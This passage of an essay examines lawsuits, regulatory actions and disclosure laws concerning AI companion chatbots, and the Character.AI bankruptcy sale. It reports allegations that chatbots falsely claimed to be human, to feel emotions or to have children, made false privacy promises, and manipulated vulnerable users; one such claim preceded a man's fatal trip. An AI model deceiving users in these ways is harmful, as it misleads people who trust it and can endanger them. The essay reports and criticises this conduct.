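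### What the states allege

Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the suit the first of its kind by a state. The suit alleges that the chatbot "preys upon children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends'", according to the Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026), and asks the court to bar the company from deceptive practices. Kentucky treats children's tendency to mistake a chatbot for a real friend as a reason to hold the company responsible, whereas the projection argument would excuse the company because the mistake is the user's.

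Jones also describes an allegation that the company used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this from them. In Danaher's terms this is closer to hidden state deception, and it would be just as serious if the characters had never claimed to feel anything. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reports that, according to an unredacted version of the complaint released in October, a user had emailed the help centre about a chatbot's aggressive replies. If that is true, the company had at least one specific warning. When the details came out, the case was still undecided and the company had already restricted open-ended chats for minors.

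OpenAI faces similar accusations about ChatGPT. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida sued the company on 1 June 2026 and is trying to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In October at least eight states were suing, seven of which had filed separate suits on the same Wednesday (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI misled the public into thinking it tests ChatGPT adequately for safety, and that its chatbots pretend to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and works with outside experts. The allegations may all concern events before August, when OpenAI released a version for teenagers.

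The allegation about safety testing doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT has a mind. If it is true, people at OpenAI said something misleading about their own work. The allegation about compassion is closer to Ana's complaint. To prove it, the states would have to show that a chatbot's manner can mislead consumers even when they know it is a chatbot. The states might win on safety testing without a court deciding the allegation about compassion.

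The states also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that lied to human users. Calling the models liars can be consistent with suing the company. If a shop assistant lies to a customer about a warranty, the customer can usually sue the shop, and the assistant has still lied. A judgment against OpenAI would settle who has to pay and what has to change, but not whether the model is a tool the company used badly or something more like a dishonest employee. Courts have practical reasons to hold the company liable either way, since it can pay damages, follow orders and keep records.

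Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports that in January 2025 three organisations sent the FTC a 67-page complaint asking it to act against Luka, the maker of Replika. They alleged that Luka had faked testimonials, used manipulative tactics to sell upgrades, and given Replika a design that took advantage of users' vulnerabilities. Receiving the complaint does not mean the FTC has found these allegations to be true.

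Four months later, Italy's data protection regulator did make findings against Luka and fined it €5 million. The regulator objected to weak age checks, the lack of a sufficient legal basis for processing emotional data, and poor transparency about how Luka used the data. It did not have to decide whether Replika's affection was false, so the fine does not prove that Replika deceived people about its love.

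### The chatbot that said it was real

In August 2025 Reuters reported on the death of a cognitively impaired man who had been talking to a Meta chatbot. According to Luria's summary of the report, the chatbot claimed to be real and suggested that he visit it at a New York apartment. He fell on his way there and died.

This case needs much less philosophy than Ana's. Whether Sam loved Ana depends on a disputed question about AI systems, but however that question is answered, no woman was waiting in that apartment. The man had a false belief about the outside world and acted on it by setting out to meet her. In Sætra's terms he was fully deceived, because he took a machine for a human being, which Ana never did.

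It still doesn't follow that anyone lied to him. If the chatbot was only an artefact, it had no intentions, and perhaps nobody at Meta wanted any user to travel to a meeting that couldn't take place. But a company that offers the public a flirtatious or friendly character can foresee that some users will ask whether it is real, and that a few of them will be easily confused. The company can test how the character answers. If it didn't, it was careless towards the people who most needed an accurate answer.

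His contribution to the mistake doesn't excuse the company either. He was less able than most people to correct the chatbot's claim from his own knowledge of the technology. A notice on the screen might have helped if he could understand and remember it, but he would then have had to decide whether to believe the small print or a friend who assured him she was real.

### Three disclosure rules

In December 2026, California, New York and the European Union all had rules in force that addressed his mistake.

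| | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law | Article 50 of the EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 | August 2026 |
| What users must be told | The chatbot is artificial and not human | They are not communicating with a human | They are interacting with an AI system |
| When | If a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Known minors must always be told, with a reminder at least every three hours | At the start, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a long conversation | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
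| Who can enforce it | Injured users can sue | The state's attorney general | National authorities |

The two American laws also require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. As Mills points out, SB 243 lets users in California sue without waiting for a regulator. But they must have been injured by a violation of the law, so a user who received every notice it requires can't sue under it merely because her companion's affection was false.

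Suppose Ana lived in New York and talked to Sam from eight in the evening until two in the morning. She would see a notice at eight, eleven and two saying that Sam wasn't human. The notices would be true, but she would already know that.

The other two rules might not require Sam's company to tell her even that much. California requires companies to notify adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that the chatbot was human. The European rule makes an exception where it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with AI. Both conditions make sense if the only possible mistake is taking a machine for a human. Neither covers a person who knows that she is talking to a machine but wrongly believes that it loves her.

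A stronger notice could say "Sam has no feelings". That would contradict Ana's belief directly, but legislators would have to take a side on whether AI systems feel anything, and a company might have to print a statement that later turned out to be false. Legislators could avoid both problems by requiring the company to describe what it did. A notice could read: "We instruct this character to say that it loves you. It would say so whether or not it felt anything." This is true on every theory of consciousness, and Ana didn't know it when she treated Sam's messages as six times likelier if someone cared.

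A chatbot's own messages could undercut even this notice. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) collected replies from "therapist" chatbots, one of which wrote, "I've lived pieces of this too." Luria mentions a Meta chatbot that joined a Facebook group discussion and claimed to have a gifted and disabled child. A user who has read that these are AI systems can work out that the claims are false, but it would be simpler for the companies to stop their chatbots from making them. Luria argues that a companion can offer emotional support without saying, "I also feel that way sometimes."

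Legislators have begun to consider rules about design. According to Mills, a Californian bill, SB 300, would restrict sexually explicit material and includes measures against manipulative engagement techniques and fostering emotional dependence. It passed a state assembly committee in August 2026. Such rules could help Ana where a notice can't, though a company would probably challenge them as restrictions on speech, and courts would then have to return to the question Conway left open.

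### When the maker goes bankrupt

All these cases and rules assume that there is a company to sue or regulate. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said the platform would close if it could not find a buyer to keep it running. The announcement linked to resources for users who needed support. KSL reported in *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026) that the company listed both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million.

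The company announced the result of an auction on 2 December. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration" for the platform, including its brand, apps and AI models. Press reports of $24.7 million for the platform count only the cash. Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Neither sale was final. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete both sales around the end of the month.

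According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as bankruptcy law allows. In such a sale the buyer gets the assets, and people with claims against the old company generally have to seek payment from the money it received. If Ana's company went bankrupt owing ordinary creditors $80 million and had $40 million to pay them, each would get half, so Ana would get $45 of the $90 she was owed. She might also not get the explanation she wanted, because the people who wrote Sam's persona and approved the update may have left.

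This complicates the view that the maker answers for the artefact, but doesn't refute it. The view is about who is responsible, and people who did wrong remain responsible after their employer is sold. But after a sale, the people who are morally responsible may no longer be the ones with the money and the power to change the product. The remedy is to look for others who took part. Garcia sued the founders personally, and she sued Google because it had allegedly supplied technology for the chatbot. Conway let her argue that Google had made a component. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reported Google's statement that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app. The commentary on Eric Goldman's blog warns that, on Conway's approach, any company that supplied a language model might be liable for whatever others built with it.

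Garcia had some evidence that Google knew of the danger. She alleged that Google employees had raised the concern in 2021, before the founders left, that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text, because people assume that somebody meant the text they are reading. If so, people at Google had predicted the mistake that, under the projection argument, is the users' alone.

The buyer becomes responsible for what it does with the platform. It can't be blamed for a character's declarations of love in 2025, but if it lets them continue, it will do so knowing about the lawsuits. The fifth of the rules that Boden and colleagues reprinted says that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot, but users may find it hard to learn who the buyer is. Smirks and Pangs came into existence on 13 November, and Character Technologies named it as the opening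 bidder the next day while trying to keep its backer secret. The judge made the company reveal that the backer was an investment firm, Octave Advisors, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

A new owner may also undo the old owner's promises. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a filing in which 40 attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors. The characters made promises too. Jones reports that in a test by consumer groups, a chatbot posing as a therapist wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The chats were now among the assets for sale. Like a promise of privacy from Sam, the chatbot's promise could count as the company's, and it was false from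 the beginning if the company was using the chats to train its models.

The company denied selling data to a data buyer. According to its notice, users' information will move with the platform so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and the buyer will receive no accounts or data of users under 18. For an adult in Ana's position, this is both comforting and threatening, because Sam can refer to her sister's wedding only if the new owner gets the conversation in which Ana described it. If the court kept her secrets from the buyer, she might lose the Sam she knew.

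The states wanted the sale to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it, and they cited cases in which the FTC had made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Such an order would stop the company and its buyer from profiting from the data. It wouldn't punish the model, which on the sceptic's assumption can't be punished. But users who loved a character would experience the loss of the model as a death. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that people whose companions end through updates, safety measures or shutdowns describe grief comparable to losing a person, and get no closure. According to the paper, more companions will end this way as governments introduce protections for vulnerable users.

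A regulator can be right to order a change that makes Ana grieve, but it would owe users like her a warning and a reason, as a company does before an update. In a bankruptcy, users can easily get neither, because the old company is leaving, the new one has just arrived, and the court deals mainly with the assets and creditors.
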